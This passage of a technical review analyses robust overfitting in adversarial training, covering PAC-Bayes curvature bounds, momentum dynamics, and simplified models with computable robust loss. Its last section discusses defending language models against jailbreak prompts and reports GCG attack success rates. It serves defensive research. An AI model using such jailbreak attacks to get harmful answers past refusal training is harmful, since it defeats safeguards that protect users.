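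The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. Opazo displaced the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their length in the most harmful direction. The loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the gradient term was typically about 11 times as large. A corrected bound that includes the gradient term held in all 71,680 tests, but it was typically 38 times too high for displacements of 1%.

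These results don't refute the PAC-Bayes argument. Its noise is symmetric, so the slope cancels, and its flatness term uses the robust loss, which already counts a successful attack as a failure. Walter and colleagues also describe only ordinary training, and they study curvature at single images, whereas Stutz and colleagues displaced the weights and ran a new attack. The uncanny valley is a bigger problem for the last-layer trace penalty. A network can reduce that penalty on an attacked image by becoming confident in the wrong class, and only the robust loss in the objective counteracts this.

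Flatness on the training images may not carry over to new ones. The complexity term of the PAC-Bayes bound accounts for this in principle, but it is vacuous at realistic noise levels. Li and Li proved a bound that instead uses global flatness, which covers the whole data distribution. Training can't optimize global flatness directly, but it can be estimated on held-out images. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness mainly on test images, and found that flatness on training images also predicted robust test loss well. The two evidently tend to be correlated across the models they compared. A method that directly optimizes flatness on the training images could still weaken this correlation, just as training error stops predicting test error once a network has memorized its data.

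## The time-resolved bound: step-size decay, curvature and momentum

Robust overfitting develops over many epochs, usually after a cut in the step size. The diffusion bound describes weights that have settled at a constant step size, and flatness measures describe a single checkpoint. Xu and Zhang therefore proved a PAC-Bayes bound whose terms change from epoch to epoch. Their theory, published in its present form in 2026, gives the spread of the weights at each stage of training as a function of step size, momentum, curvature and gradient noise. The first version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), used a simpler measure that combines weight norms with curvature.

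### Momentum gradient descent as a linear system

Momentum carries a fraction κ of each update over into the next one, and the usual value is κ = 0.9. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so we can look at one eigenvector of the Hessian at a time. Let w be the distance from the minimum along that direction and λ the curvature. (In this section λ always means curvature.) The batch gradient is λw plus noise ξ of variance γ. Each update is then

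v ← κv + λw + ξ

w ← w − αv

If every gradient were 1, v would approach 1/(1 − κ), which is 10 at κ = 0.9, so momentum makes the effective step size ten times as large.

The new pair (w, v) is a linear function of the old pair plus noise. If the 2 × 2 matrix P contains the variances of w and v and their covariance, one update changes it to

P ← M P Mᵀ + γ·qqᵀ, with M = [1 − αλ, −ακ; λ, κ] and q = (−α, 1)

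where the semicolon separates the rows of M. The top-left entry of P is σ², the variance of the weight. After a cut in the step size, the calculation continues from the old P with the new α. If α, λ and γ then stay constant, P settles, and

σ² = αγ / ( (1 − κ) · λ · (2 − αλ/(1 + κ)) )

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives this variance for any noise with a finite covariance. Without momentum and with a small αλ, the variance becomes αγ/(2λ), as in the earlier one-weight example.

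When αλ is small, the step size and the momentum matter only through the ratio α/(1 − κ). Raising κ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the variance, and halving α at the same time cancels the increase. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that a longer momentum memory reduces the effect of gradient noise only if the step size is also reduced.

### The limit on curvature

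The last factor in the formula for σ² reaches zero when αλ = 2(1 + κ). Beyond that point every update overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weights leave the region. A minimum can hold the weights only if

λ < 2(1 + κ)/α

With κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a step size of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Large steps therefore keep training out of sharp minima, and each tenfold cut in the step size lets training reach minima up to ten times as sharp.

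The curvature can grow up to the limit but doesn't have to. In Feng and Paudice's full-batch experiments, it fell well below the limit late in adversarial training, so the limit may not be what keeps it low.

The true limit is also lower for small batches, because the curvature varies from batch to batch, while the linear model assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere. For example, suppose there is no momentum, and along some direction half the batches have a curvature of 2λ and the other half have zero curvature. The average squared distance from the minimum then shrinks only if λ is below 1/α, half the usual limit of 2/α. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proves more generally that mini-batch training can become unstable while the curvature of the full loss is still below 2/α.

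In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) trained with momentum and tracked the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. With large batches, this curvature settled near the full-batch limit of 2(1 + κ)/α, where κ is the momentum and α the step size. With small batches, it settled near 2(1 − κ)/α. At κ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, these values are 38 and 2. When they restarted training from a checkpoint with a slightly larger step size or smaller batches, the loss jumped before settling again, which suggests that training was at a stability limit.

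They used small networks and the squared loss, and they place much of practical CIFAR-10 training between the two regimes. The effect can also be slight. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the full-batch curvature settled at about 200 with batches of 100 and at 208 with full-batch training. The figure of 38 is therefore probably too high for batches of 128, but it's unclear by how much. Both of Andreyev and colleagues' limits are inversely proportional to α, so the tenfold increase at each cut holds whichever limit applies.

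### The terms of the bound

At each epoch t, the posterior is a Gaussian whose variance in direction i is σᵢ². The prior is a Gaussian with variance v₀ in every direction. Let β be the free parameter of the PAC-Bayes bound, which earlier sections called λ. With probability at least 1 − p,

average robust test loss ≤ R + S + ½Σλᵢσᵢ² + (1/2β)·( −Σ ln σᵢ² + Σσᵢ²/v₀ + D²/v₀ ) + constant

- R is the robust training loss at the current weights.
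- S is the change in training loss between the current weights and the center of the posterior. Once the distribution has settled, S is −½Σgᵢ²/λᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope in direction i.
- ½Σλᵢσᵢ² is the curvature-weighted variance, the average rise in training loss caused by the scatter of the weights.
- −Σ ln σᵢ² is the log-determinant term, which grows as the posterior contracts.
- Σσᵢ²/v₀ is the trace term, which grows as the posterior spreads out.
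- D is the distance between the centers of the posterior and the prior.
- The constant depends on β, p, v₀, the number of weights, the number of training examples and the largest possible loss.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so tracking it over 200 epochs doesn't lower the probability that it holds. The experiments use cross-entropy loss, which is unbounded. For this case, Xu and Zhang point to variants of the theorem that would change the constants but not the terms that depend on the posterior.

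R, S and the curvature-weighted variance add up to the average robust training loss over the posterior. Liu and colleagues likewise equate the variance term with the average training loss above the minimum. When the variance term rises, the bound on the robust test loss and the average robust training loss rise by the same amount, so the bound on the gap, which depends only on the remaining terms, doesn't change.

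### One direction through the schedule

The table shows one direction under the usual schedule, with κ = 0.9 and an initial curvature of 10. After the first step-size cut, the curvature grows fourfold and the noise variance twofold, roughly as Xu and Zhang measured. All variances are settled values. The last column shows how much the log-determinant term has added to the bound since the first row, with β = √50,000 (about 224), as in Xu and Zhang's calculations.

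| Stage | Step size | λ | Noise variance | λσ² | Added by log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | 0.1 | 10 | γ | 0.68γ | 0 |
| Just after it | 0.01 | 10 | γ | 0.05γ | 0.0058 |
| Before the second cut | 0.01 | 40 | 2γ | 0.11γ | 0.0071 |
| Just after it | 0.001 | 40 | 2γ | 0.01γ | 0.0125 |

At the first step-size cut, λσ² falls by more than 90%. The weights stop bouncing around the minimum, the loss drops, and robust test accuracy improves. λσ² then doubles as curvature and noise grow, and robust test accuracy declines. The curvature of 40 in the third row would have slightly exceeded the limit of 38 at the old step size.

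"Just after" means within a few dozen updates. In this direction, the recursion brings λσ² to within 3% of its new value after 60 updates, less than a sixth of an epoch. The adjustment takes several epochs only in directions with curvature below about 0.005. The recursion therefore doesn't explain a decline over 50 epochs in sharp directions. That decline has to come from the growth of λ and γ, which Xu and Zhang measure but don't predict.

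Nearly all of the rise in λσ² comes from the doubled noise. Curvature contributes little because, well below the stability limit, the λ in λσ² cancels the one in the denominator of σ², leaving about αγ/(2(1 − κ)). Quadrupling the curvature alone would have raised λσ² by 9%. The trace term partly offsets the rise in λσ². With Xu and Zhang's prior variance of 0.000493, the variance and trace terms together rise by 40% between the two cuts, compared with 118% for the variance term alone.

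The second step-size cut, at epoch 150, is a problem for an explanation based on λσ². Because λσ² falls elevenfold there, robust test accuracy should improve again, but it kept falling in the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues. To cancel the fall in λσ², the noise variance would have to grow about elevenfold.

The log-determinant term fits better because it rises at both cuts and between them, and it is part of the gap. Curvature also affects it, since σ² falls as λ grows. However, the term rises at the first cut, where the bound as a whole is supposed to fall. In this direction, the other terms fall enough to more than offset that rise only if γ is above about 0.01.

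Whether a larger step size tightens the bound therefore depends on the noise. For a curvature of 10, the sum of the terms is smallest at σ² = 0.00023. If γ is 0.1, even a step size of 0.01 puts the variance above this value, and if γ is 0.001, a step size of 0.1 leaves it below. The diffusion bound is tighter for a large α/b, but that holds here only when the variance is below the minimizing value.

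### What the training runs showed

Xu and Zhang trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in three ways: ordinary training, PGD training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and AWP. All runs used batches of 128 and the usual schedule. At each epoch, they used 128 random batches to estimate the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues and the variance of the batch gradient along the corresponding directions. These measurements took about 155 GPU-hours, compared with 65 for the training.

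In PGD training, the leading curvature and the gradient noise grew after the first step-size cut, as in the table. The largest eigenvalues were higher than in ordinary training, which reached both low training loss and low curvature. AWP kept the curvature down and the 20th eigenvalue constant, but its robust training loss fell less than in PGD training.

AWP comes closest to an experiment on curvature because it limits sharpness directly. But it also fits the training images less well, which may itself narrow the gap. Xu and Zhang acknowledge part of this trade-off, warning that too strong a penalty on sharpness can hurt optimization.

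They then repeated the measurements with other settings. The table compares four of these changes with the standard PGD run.

| Change | Leading curvature | Gradient noise | Robust test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger radius (2/255 to 12/255) | higher | higher | worse |
| Larger batches (64 to 256) | similar | much lower | stronger late decline |
| CIFAR-100 | much higher | much higher | stronger late decline |
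| Extra unlabeled images | between PGD training and AWP | between PGD training and AWP | better |

In the batch-size runs, robust test performance declined more with larger batches. This supports the log-determinant term, because larger batches reduce the noise, which shrinks σ² and raises that term. The curvature-weighted variance would predict a smaller decline. The explanation therefore requires that more noise after the step-size cut raises the bound through λσ², and that less noise in large batches raises it through −ln σ². The theory allows both, but this means it can be made to fit almost any relationship between noise and robust test loss.

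Another problem with the batch-size runs is that most of the difference in noise variance must come from the networks having reached different weights. At the same weights, batches of 256 have a quarter of the noise variance of batches of 64, but Xu and Zhang report differences of orders of magnitude. Because the number of epochs was fixed, training with the smaller batches also took four times as many updates. Cao and colleagues found more late decline with smaller batches at this radius, though they used much larger batches overall and no momentum.

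For the larger radius and for CIFAR-100, the log-determinant term predicts more overfitting only if curvature increased by a larger factor than noise. Both increased, but that doesn't show which increased by the larger factor. A harder task could also produce all the differences in these two rows.

On SVHN, curvature and noise were lower than on CIFAR-10 and changed more smoothly after the cuts, which Xu and Zhang attribute to an easier task. This should mean less robust overfitting. But in the experiments of Wu, Xia and Wang, PGD training lost the most points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint on SVHN and the fewest on CIFAR-100, the reverse of the order by curvature. (As a share of the best accuracy, CIFAR-100 lost the most.)

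Results were similar for a wide 34-layer network, for TRADES, and for Imagenette at a radius of 4/255. In the wide network, the robust test loss rose after the step-size cut, together with the leading curvature and the log-determinant term. Xu and Zhang also tried cutting the step size a hundredfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The variance and log-determinant terms changed abruptly at both cuts. Curvature and noise grew more mildly with a single tenfold cut.

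### Why curvature might grow

Xu and Zhang also offer a reason why adversarial training raises the curvature. For a small ℓ2 attack, the robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the input gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights adds a positive term to the Hessian. Along a direction u in weight space, this term is

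ε · ‖Ju‖² / ‖input gradient‖

where J describes how the input gradient changes with the weights. With ε = 0.5 and ‖Ju‖ = 2, the term is 2 for an input gradient of length 1 and 8 for one of length 0.25. Adversarial training shrinks the input gradient, so the term should grow.

However, the full second derivative also contains a negative correction, which Xu and Zhang drop as negligible. This correction can cancel the positive term completely. With a single input value, the length of the input gradient g is just |g|. Away from zero, its second derivative with respect to a weight is g″ or −g″, because the correction cancels the positive term (g′)²/|g|. In general, the positive term remains only to the extent that changing the weights changes the input gradient's direction. Xu and Zhang argue that in a well-fitted network J reduces to an outer product of the input and weight gradients of the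 network's output. For a network with one output, changing the weights then changes the input gradient's length but not its direction, so the correction cancels the entire positive term.

All these runs used ℓ∞ attacks, for which the formula counts only pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. For most weight values, no pixel meets that condition, so the extra term vanishes. Curvature did grow in the measurements, but this derivation doesn't explain why.

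### The Weight-Curvature Index

In the 2024 version, Xu and Zhang gave each layer its own noise variance, the same in the prior and the posterior, and chose the value that makes the bound smallest. A layer with weight matrix W and Hessian H contributes ‖W‖_F²/(2βσ²) through the KL divergence and at most σ² · trace(H) through the training loss. With the best σ², the sum is √(2/β) times ‖W‖_F · √trace(H). The Weight-Curvature Index adds up these products:

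WCI = Σ_k ‖W_k‖_F · √trace(H_k)

A layer with a norm of 10 and a trace of 40 contributes about 63 to the index. Unlike the last-layer trace penalty, the index stays the same when weights are rescaled between the layers of a ReLU network.

The index rose and fell with the robust generalization gap during PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, including when several regularization methods were used. The weight norms mattered most early in training and the Hessian trace after epoch 100. Xu and Zhang describe the correlation as strong, but they also report large fluctuations in the index. Many quantities rise after the step-size cut, and any of them would correlate with the gap within a single run. To be a useful predictor, the index would have to rank networks from different runs. In describing its metrics, the paper also confusingly defines the generalization gap as the difference between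 standard and robust error rates, rather than between performance on training and test data.

Xu and Zhang then used the index to control the step size, lowering it after epoch 100 whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% for the usual schedule and 50.85% for a cyclic one. The best checkpoint improved much less, from 53.04% to 53.80%. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well. Training took 6.5 times as long. A very small step size by itself keeps a network near its best checkpoint, so the comparison needs a control that lowers the step size just as much without computing the index.

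### How far the assumptions hold

The theory treats the loss as quadratic, although the curvature quadruples between the two cuts. A new quadratic approximation at every epoch can still follow the sharp directions, because they settle within a fraction of an epoch. Directions with negative curvature have no stationary variance, and Xu and Zhang leave them out of the stationary calculation.

Experiments on ordinary training provide independent support for the quadratic model. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) continued training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different step sizes, batch sizes and momentum values. After fitting a single constant, the quadratic model accurately predicted the average length of an update at every setting. But the networks as a whole never settled. Their distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number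 of updates, long after their accuracy had stopped improving. The stationary formula may therefore describe the sharp directions well and the flat ones badly.

The theory also requires the Hessian and the noise covariance to commute, meaning they have the same eigenvectors, so that it can treat each direction separately. Xu and Zhang tested this within the 20 measured directions. The noise covariance was close to diagonal there throughout PGD training and AWP, and most of the gradient lay in those directions. Both properties weakened late in ordinary training, so the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is less reliable than the one between PGD training and AWP. The test can't detect correlations between noise in the 20 directions and noise elsewhere.

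The variance formula doesn't require Gaussian noise, but the KL divergence formula requires a Gaussian posterior. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest divergence from a Gaussian prior, so if the real weights are not Gaussian, the calculated divergence is too low. An analyst may still choose a Gaussian posterior, but the bound then applies to weights drawn from that Gaussian, not to the weights that training produces.

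The posterior's contraction depends on noise growing more slowly than curvature. A common approximation treats the two as proportional, which would make σ² nearly equal in every direction. Kunin and colleagues observed something close to this in a network whose path covered two directions about equally, although their curvatures differed by a factor of about six. If noise had also grown fourfold in the adversarially trained network, σ² would have risen by 9% and the log-determinant term would have fallen slightly. A sample of 128 batches is large enough to distinguish a twofold increase from a fourfold one, so the measurements support contraction along the sharpest directions.

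### The directions nobody measured

The network has about 11 million directions, one for each weight. Xu and Zhang say their sums over 20 directions only track trends over time and don't approximate the full bound. They also prove that the trend in the 20 directions matches the full trend if the variances in the remaining directions hardly change.

That condition is extremely strict. Between the two cuts, the logarithms in 20 directions like the one in the table change by about 12 in total. If the variances in the other 11 million directions all changed with the same sign, by one part in a million on average, they would contribute almost as much.

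When the step size is cut, the variance falls by a factor of about ten in every direction that has time to settle, so the condition fails outright in those directions. If this happens in just 1% of the directions, the log-determinant term adds about 570 to the bound, compared with 0.12 from the top 20. The distance term may be larger still, adding about 24,600 if each weight lies one prior standard deviation from the center of the prior.

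Xu and Zhang checked the trace and distance terms, which their main analysis leaves out, and found them much smaller than the log-determinant term after the cuts. But this check also covers only the top 20 directions. None of their experiments shows that the full bound rises when robust test loss rises, or that it is ever small enough to guarantee anything. Their measurements are evidence about the sharpest directions of the loss, and the theorem suggests but doesn't establish a link between those directions and the generalization gap.

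### Explaining a known curve

Rice and colleagues described the course of robust overfitting years before this theory appeared, so the theory's agreement with the standard CIFAR-10 run is weak evidence for it. The runs with other settings are better tests, but most only show the same quantities moving together again. They don't predict how large the decline will be or when it will begin.

An experiment in the 2024 version comes closer to a real test. Xu and Zhang first cut the step size at epoch 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the curves after the cut looked much alike. This supports the cut as a trigger and counts against any explanation based on the sum of all step sizes, which differs greatly between these runs. The theory is also compatible with the runs of Xiao and colleagues at a constant step size of 0.01, where robust accuracy declined without any cut, because the curvature limit there is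 380 from the start. But that explanation would need evidence that curvature and noise also grew in those runs.

Other explanations of robust overfitting predict the same timing. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and final checkpoints and finds test images that both classify correctly without an attack, but that only the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack. It argues that the network has memorized noise in the training images, which the attacker can exploit. Wei and colleagues list explanations based on label noise and on differences in loss between training examples, and add one based on features that several classes share.

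Growing curvature may be a side effect of memorization, since fitting individual noisy images can require sharp changes in the loss. To separate the two, an experimenter could replace a known share of the training labels with random ones and train with and without a limit on curvature. If curvature drives robust overfitting, then of two networks that have memorized the same number of random labels, the one with higher curvature should have the larger robust generalization gap.

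## Simplified models in which robust test loss can be computed or tightly bounded

The explanations so far rest on upper bounds or on quantities that rise together during training. In a few models, the data and the network are simple enough that we can compute the robust test loss or bound it directly. With these models, we can check more directly how step size, batch size, radius and training time affect that loss.

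### Linear regression on fresh examples

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations for stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks that become exact as the number of input dimensions grows. The theory also covers logistic regression, but linear regression is simpler. Take inputs x with d independent Gaussian values of variance 1, and labels y = ⟨w*, x⟩ for an unknown vector w* of length 1. The model predicts ⟨w, x⟩, and its loss is ½r², where r = ⟨w, x⟩ − y is the error. The attacker moves x along w in whichever direction makes the error worse, which raises |r| to |r| + ε‖w‖. With s for the sign of r, one update is

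w ← w − (α/d) · (r + sε‖w‖) · (x + sεw/‖w‖)

Each update uses a single example that the model has never seen, so the batch size is always 1.

When d is large, the random fluctuations average out and the robust test loss follows a fixed curve. Let R = ½‖w − w*‖² be the test loss without an attack. The error r is Gaussian with variance 2R, so |r| averages √(2/π)·√(2R), and

robust test loss = R + √(2/π)·ε‖w‖·√(2R) + ½ε²‖w‖²

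We need to follow only two numbers, the squared length N = ‖w‖² and the alignment m = ⟨w, w*⟩. If t is the number of updates divided by d, and q = ‖w‖/√(2R), Sabelli's equations become

dm/dt = −α·( A(m − 1) + Bm )

dN/dt = −2α·( A(N − m) + BN ) + 2α² · (robust test loss)

A = 1 + √(2/π)·εq and B = ε² + √(2/π)·ε/q

A pulls the weights toward w*, and B pulls them toward zero, like weight decay. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary regression with step size αA and weight decay B/A, both of which change during training. The last term of the second equation comes from gradient noise, which lengthens w.

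For ε = 1, the equations have a steady state at q = 1. There A = B = 1.80, the first equation gives m = ½, and the second gives N = 1/(4 − 2α). The robust test loss is then

1.80·N = 0.449 / (1 − α/2)

The table also includes a smaller radius, for which we can solve the same equations numerically. Both columns assume that q settles, which it does in Sabelli's simulations, though there is no general proof.

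| Step size | Final robust test loss, ε = 0.5 | Final robust test loss, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.125 | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.599 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.899 |

Without an attack, the final loss would be zero at all these step sizes, because the gradient noise shrinks to zero along with the errors. Under attack, the errors never disappear, so the noise keeps perturbing the weights. A model with all weights at zero has a robust test loss of 0.5, so at ε = 1 training with a step size of 0.5 ends up worse than not training. Smaller steps are slower, however. Near the end of training at ε = 1, the alignment covers 63% of its remaining distance in about 18d updates at α = 0.1, compared with 1.7d at α = 0.5. A sensible schedule therefore starts with large steps and then shrinks them.

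Sabelli doesn't treat larger batches, but the result extends to them easily. Averaging over b fresh examples, with b much smaller than d, divides the noise term by b, and the final loss at ε = 1 becomes 0.449/(1 − α/(2b)). Step size and batch size then act through the ratio α/b, as in the diffusion model. Here a larger ratio always raises the final robust test loss, whereas Sun and colleagues used the diffusion bound to recommend a larger ratio. The two results don't formally conflict, because their bound concerns only the gap, and these equations don't track the loss on examples the model has already used. The extra loss corresponds to the term L²α in Xiao and colleagues' bound on robust test loss, which further training doesn't reduce either.

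The model also reproduces the drop in robust test loss that follows a cut in the step size, but in the model the loss then stays at the lower level. The later rise seen on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something the model lacks, and the most obvious candidate is training on the same images many times.

The effect of the attack radius changes at two thresholds. With very small steps and a radius below √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the weights converge to w*, as they do without an attack. They converge to a shortened copy of w* if the radius is between 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, and to zero if it is larger. If inputs vary less in some directions than in others, the attack shrinks the weights most in the low-variance directions. The attack term in the stability bound is proportional to ε, so it has no such thresholds.

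### Very wide networks

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) studies fully connected networks trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, in the limit where their layers become infinitely wide. Each weight then barely moves during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights, and the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) describes training completely. This kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at x and x′. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x.

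Suppose the network has one output and the loss is the squared error. If e(0) lists the errors on the training examples at the start, ordinary training for a time t leaves the errors

e(t) = exp(−Θt) · e(0)

For an attack of constant strength, the errors on the original images become

e(t) = exp(−ΘCt) · e(0)

where C is a diagonal matrix with one entry cᵢ for each training example. The modeled attack starts at the training image and follows the gradient of the loss uphill for a fixed time, with no limit on the distance. This multiplies the error by cᵢ = exp(a·gᵢ²), where a is the strength of the attack and gᵢ is the length of the output's input gradient at that image. The network therefore learns example i as if its own clock ran cᵢ times as fast.

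Suppose two examples don't influence each other, with Θ = 1 for each and factors of 1 and 3. At t = 0.5, adversarial training has removed 39% of the first error and 78% of the second, while ordinary training has removed 39% of both. By t = 10, both methods have removed practically all of both errors, so the networks that differed midway through training end up practically the same.

In Fu and Wang's theory, a network loses robustness during long adversarial training because the training changes only how fast the network fits each example. Once it has fitted them all, it is the same network that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping helps because it ends training while the network still fits some examples better than others. The proof assumes that the attack is small.

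To test the idea, Fu and Wang built Adv-NTK, which chooses the products cᵢt directly to minimize the robust loss on 2,000 held-out images. The table shows robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with 12,000 training images in total.

| Network | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
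| 5 fully connected layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |

Unequal fitting can evidently make a network more robust. But Adv-NTK chooses the degrees of fit by attacking held-out images, so its success doesn't show that adversarial training produces similar values and later loses them. Some of the methods it beat also scored 10.00%, the accuracy of random guessing. Adv-NTK never beat the best checkpoint of a finite network, which Fu and Wang attribute to nonlinear effects that their theory leaves out.

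The weakest part of the theory is its model of the attack. Suppose a network predicts exactly 1 for an image labelled 1, and its output changes by 2 per unit of movement in the input. A real attack of radius 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.2 and raise the loss, defined as half the squared error, from 0 to 0.02. The modeled attack starts at the original image, where the gradient of the loss is zero, so it never moves. In the theory, training therefore stops changing a network once it fits the original images exactly, whereas PGD, which starts from a random perturbation, would still find changes that raise the loss.

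Real networks don't match the predicted endpoint either. Ordinary training leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy, even on its training images. But after 200 epochs of adversarial training, Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified 48.6% of attacked test images correctly, and its accuracy on attacked training images was still rising.

Step size affects the theory's predictions only through training time, which is the sum of the step sizes. Halving the step size therefore doubles the best number of training steps, as in the stability bound. The theory also has the same problem as that bound under the usual step-size schedule, where most of the sum accumulates while robust accuracy is still improving. Training uses the gradient over the whole dataset, so batch size and gradient noise have no effect.

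### Overfitting without harm in a small transformer

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen under adversarial attack.

In this data model, an input consists of M patches, each a vector of d numbers. The first patch is a signal, μ₊ for the label +1 and μ₋ for the label −1. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to the signals. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), compares the signal's length with that of a typical noise patch.

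The network has one attention layer, which takes weighted averages of the patches, followed by a fixed output layer. The attacker may move every patch by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. Training uses the exact worst perturbation and full-batch gradient descent with very small steps, and it continues until the robust training loss reaches a small target u. With n training examples and an attention layer of width h, the outcome depends on the radius:

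- **Small radius, up to the order of ‖μ‖/ln h.** The network learns to give the signal patch more weight, almost as in ordinary training. It generalizes well if n·SNR² exceeds a constant.
- **Moderate radius, up to the order of ‖μ‖.** The attack prevents the attention layer from learning, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the network acts as a linear classifier. It can still generalize, but n·SNR² must be of order 1/u, and training takes M times as many steps.
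- **Large radius, ‖μ‖ or more.** Every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases,

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · (‖μ‖²/σ²) · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. At ε = 0 this is the bound on ordinary test error. If that bound is 10⁻⁸, the robust bound at ε = ‖μ‖/4 is about 0.00003. The radius matters only in comparison with the signal, much as the deep-network bound depends on weight norms only in comparison with the margin.

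The formula can't hold for every ε up to ‖μ‖. The two signals are √2·‖μ‖ apart, so with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖ the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Because the other patches carry no information about the label, every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%. The collapsed linear network reaches 50% robust error at a radius of only 0.71‖μ‖/M, or about 4% of ‖μ‖ for 16 patches, because the attacker can shift all M patches in the same harmful direction. The theorem treats M as a constant, so it doesn't show this dependence.

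In experiments with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues used 2 to 22 training examples with 16 patches each and a perturbation radius of 5% of the signal. They stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01. Robust test accuracy was high where n·SNR² exceeded a constant and low elsewhere, as predicted. Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet gave similar results, including with a full-size vision transformer. In these tests they added Gaussian noise to the images to control the signal-to-noise ratio, so they didn't measure the ratio in natural images.

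The number of steps is proportional to 1/(αu‖μ‖²), so a smaller step size α only makes training longer. Halving the target loss u doubles the number of steps, which would double the attack term in the convex stability bound but leaves the bound on robust test error here unchanged. However, the theorem also requires d to grow at least as fast as 1/u⁴, so it doesn't guarantee that training on one fixed dataset can continue indefinitely without harm.

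All labels in this model are correct, so the network can reach a low loss by using the signal, without memorizing mislabelled examples. The result shows that a very low robust training loss need not be harmful, but it doesn't cover the memorization of label noise, one of the proposed causes of robust overfitting.

### Language models and attacks on embeddings

Adversarial training can also protect language models from jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers that the model should refuse. Searching for such prompts during training is slow. A faster method perturbs the embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent pieces of text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) examines why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the text itself.

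They replace the language model with a single layer of linear attention, and the prompts with small regression problems. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input and its label, all from one random linear function, followed by a new input whose label the model has to predict. An embedding matrix W first transforms the inputs. During training, the attacker may move each of the N embedded inputs by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last M original inputs by up to ρ each. For a model that minimizes an upper bound on its adversarial training loss,

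robust test loss ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

The bound increases with the length of the attacked suffix (M) and the test radius (ρ), and decreases with prompt length (N) and the training radius (ε). If the embedding matrix has three singular values of 1, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) falls from 3 at ε = 0 to 1.5 at ε = 1. With singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 16.1 at ε = 1, so the bound is lower for embedding matrices that stretch all directions about equally.

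The stability bound rises with the training radius, but there the test attack grows too. Here the test attack's radius ρ stays fixed while the training radius ε grows, so the two results are not directly comparable. Part of the apparent benefit of a large ε is also misleading. In the formula for the trained model, a very large ε with a fixed W shrinks every prediction to zero, which makes the model immune to attack but useless. Its loss is then a constant, which the O(1) term absorbs, so the bound keeps falling as the model stops using its prompt.

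Fu and Wang then added a penalty on the variance of the singular values when training six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares three of them with and without the penalty. GCG is an attack that appends an optimized string of text to the prompt. The last two columns show how often an evaluator preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

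| Model | GCG success, without | GCG success, with | Preferred answers, without | Preferred answers, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.66% | 65.13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.51% | 65.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.71% | 29.74% |

The penalty improved the balance between safety and usefulness for Llama-2, but Llama-3.1 lost much of its usefulness for a one-point gain against GCG. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. This difference alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and slightly easier to attack. When they varied the penalty's strength fivefold on two models, neither safety nor usefulness showed a consistent trend. They kept the training radius at 0.05 throughout, so the experiments don't test its predicted effect.

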